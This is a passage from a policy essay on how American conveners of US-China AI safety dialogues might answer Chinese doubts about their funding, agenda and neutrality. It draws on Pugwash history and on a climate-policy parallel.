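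The Soviet members of Pugwash behaved much as Edelman's argument predicts. The Americans' anxiety about publicity bewildered Topchiev, but he accepted their conditions because he wanted the conferences to reach decision-makers in Washington.

A shared interest in safety helps less when the two countries have to decide how much each must give up for it. A limit on the most capable models would mainly affect American companies today, while a limit on computing power could make China's shortage of advanced chips permanent. Sarah Beran of the National Committee told NPR that both sides worry about "being held back" and about AI "being used as a cudgel". A convener could favour one country by choosing which limit to discuss.

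Participants also have to trust the host on matters they cannot check, such as whether it keeps their remarks confidential or describes them accurately to American officials. The host therefore has to be fair, even though a shared danger may make neutrality unnecessary.

### What a convener can change

A convener could respond to Chinese doubts by changing its funding, agenda or legal structure. Each change below has at least a partial precedent.

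| Change | Precedent | Objection it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose all donors | Brookings' annual donor list | The money may secretly come from a government |
| Find more funders | Pugwash's travel fund in 1958 | One donor can close the dialogue |
| Take money from third countries | Austrian public money for Pugwash in 1958 | All the money is American |
| Set the agenda jointly | The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary | Americans choose the questions |
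| Add Chinese or third-country board members | Pugwash's international committee | Americans make the final decisions |
| Register outside the United States | Pugwash's base in London (a partial precedent) | The convener answers to American law |

The suspicion of secret government money has some historical basis. Evangelista (2025) reports in *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States* that the American government secretly funded research on peace and security into the 1960s. A published donor list may be incomplete, but a convener caught leaving a donor out would be badly embarrassed.

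*Big Ideas and Big Money* (Freeman and Cleveland-Stout, 2025) describes a public database that scores the top 50 American think tanks out of five for transparency. The database tracks money from foreign governments, the American government and Pentagon contractors, so a high score would reveal little about private donors such as Tallinn. A convener could do better by listing who paid for each dialogue, and how much. It might lose donors who prefer anonymity, and any Chinese name on the list would attract attention in Washington.

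Adding donors does not always end dependence on one of them. About a dozen people contributed to the American scientists' travel to the 1958 Pugwash conference in Austria, but $10,000 of the $24,000 still came from Eaton. Raising money from many sources also takes time that a small staff could spend on the meeting. And each new donor brings its own connections. Packard, for example, helped start the programme that became Energy Foundation China, which Senator Ted Cruz has accused of serving Beijing. A critic in Congress could use that link to attack SAIF.

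Public funding from Austria, a third country, helped the Pugwash organisers hold a large conference on neutral ground. Austria also gained some prestige, since its president spoke at the closing ceremony. Other donors may expect more, as Eaton and Onassis did when they tried to choose the location.

The donor's country matters too. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks have had Australian money and SAIF has had a gift from an Estonian, but both donors come from countries allied with the United States. Guest and colleagues found a similar problem with participants. Among the ten countries that produced the most AI research, apart from the United States and China, only India was not a clear American ally. Money from Singapore or Switzerland might be more convincingly neutral, although American critics would probably ask what a foreign government expected in return.

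A common fund could make individual donors less important. The IDAIS statement from Venice, which Gardels reprints, proposed independent funds for AI safety research with contributions from states, philanthropists and companies. A similar fund for dialogues would prevent any donor from sponsoring a particular meeting, but someone would still have to choose its managers.

Sharing control of the agenda is the most useful change for participants, because they can see whether it has happened. Brookings and Tsinghua CISS did this with their glossary, and Andrew Yao helped convene IDAIS from the start. But either side can then block a subject, and the Chinese partner may have to consult its superiors before agreeing to one.

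Joint work on policy can also bring accusations of private diplomacy. American critics said Eaton's meetings with Khrushchev broke the Logan Act of 1799, which restricts private citizens' dealings with foreign governments over disputes with the United States. The 2023 guide suggests reminding everyone that participants represent only themselves.

From 1958 the Pugwash committee had three members each from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. In 1962 this became two from each country, plus one from Eastern Europe, one from Western Europe and one from India or Japan. Kraft and Sachse think the members learned to understand each other's political position at home, and some became friends. But the Soviet members had direct links to the Kremlin, while leading Western members such as Rotblat were political outsiders.

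Adding a Chinese board member to an American nonprofit would create a similar imbalance. The member would have a say over the nonprofit's money and staff while probably working for a Chinese state institution, and critics in Washington could call this foreign control. A Singaporean or Indian member would be easier to defend in Washington but would do less to answer the Chinese objection. One compromise would be a joint committee with power over the agenda but not the budget.

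Pugwash also shows that reducing a donor's influence can increase a government's. As part of its 1960 effort to sideline Eaton, the donor, the committee agreed to replace Royon with Pavlichenko, the KGB translator, as secretary.

Moving the convener's legal registration abroad would probably achieve the least. The Pugwash committee worked from London, but American newspapers still treated the conferences as Eaton's. Pugwash did not formally register as an international nongovernmental organisation until 1991, because influential members thought registration would reduce its independence and slow its response to a crisis.

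If SAIF moved to Geneva, its American donors would find it harder to deduct their gifts from tax. Its money would still come from the same people, and Chinese law would still treat it as a foreign nonprofit. Critics in Washington might suspect it of trying to escape American scrutiny.

### Chan's climate parallel

Even an impartial American convener could be poorly placed to persuade Beijing. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) argues that Chinese policymakers will take large-scale AI risks more seriously if they see AI safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. Chan works at Brookings, so he is not hostile to American conveners.

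His example is climate change. China was a founding member of the United Nations' climate science panel in 1988, but it resisted binding limits on its emissions because it needed energy to grow. In the 1980s and 1990s, peak electricity demand often exceeded supply by 10 to 20 per cent. Some Chinese commentators described foreign pressure as a "low-carbon conspiracy" to slow their country's development, much as others now describe American calls to slow AI.

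Chan thinks attitudes changed after China studied the danger of climate change for itself. Twelve government agencies spent four years on an assessment, published in 2006, which found that climate change was already threatening China's ecosystems and food supply. Chan does not think concern about imported oil and gas fully explains the change, because China is also trying to move away from its abundant coal.

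His timeline also fits an economic explanation. In 2007, a year after the assessment, President Hu Jintao still said that economic development came first for developing countries. The conspiracy talk stopped only after 2011, when clean technology became a central part of China's five-year plan, and Chan acknowledges that censorship may have helped end it. Clean technology also gave China products to sell. AI safety might help companies sell more reliable systems, but a ban on a dangerous system offers no similar reward. A drought is also easier to measure than the chance that a future AI system will escape human control.

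Conveners could still draw on the climate parallel by offering technical help to Chinese institutions that want to assess AI risks themselves, and accepting whatever those institutions conclude. China had belonged to the international climate panel for 18 years before its own climate assessment appeared, so foreign contacts may have helped to prepare for it. But any such help would have to be public, because a convener that quietly tried to make its own concerns look Chinese would be doing what Beijing's security officials accuse foreign nonprofits of doing.

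### Claims a convener can and cannot defend

Some claims are defensible if the convener's records support them. A slightly stronger version of the same claim can be impossible to defend.

| Defensible, if true | Not defensible |
|---|---|
| "These are our donors, and none of them chose the topics or guests." | "Our funding has no influence on us." |
| "No government directs our work." | "We have no connection with the American government." |
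| "We think AI could cause a catastrophe, and we welcome people who disagree." | "We are neutral about AI." |
| "Our Chinese partner helped to set the agenda and could reject the text." | "Both delegations were equally free to speak." |
| "These Chinese experts signed this statement." | "China agrees with this statement." |
| "We will not reveal who said what." | "No government will learn who said what." |

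Carnegie is well placed to make the claim about topics and guests because of its donor rules. SAIF would need to publish a full donor list and a similar rule before making the same claim. Brookings can say that no government directs its work, but it should add that it accepts some government money.
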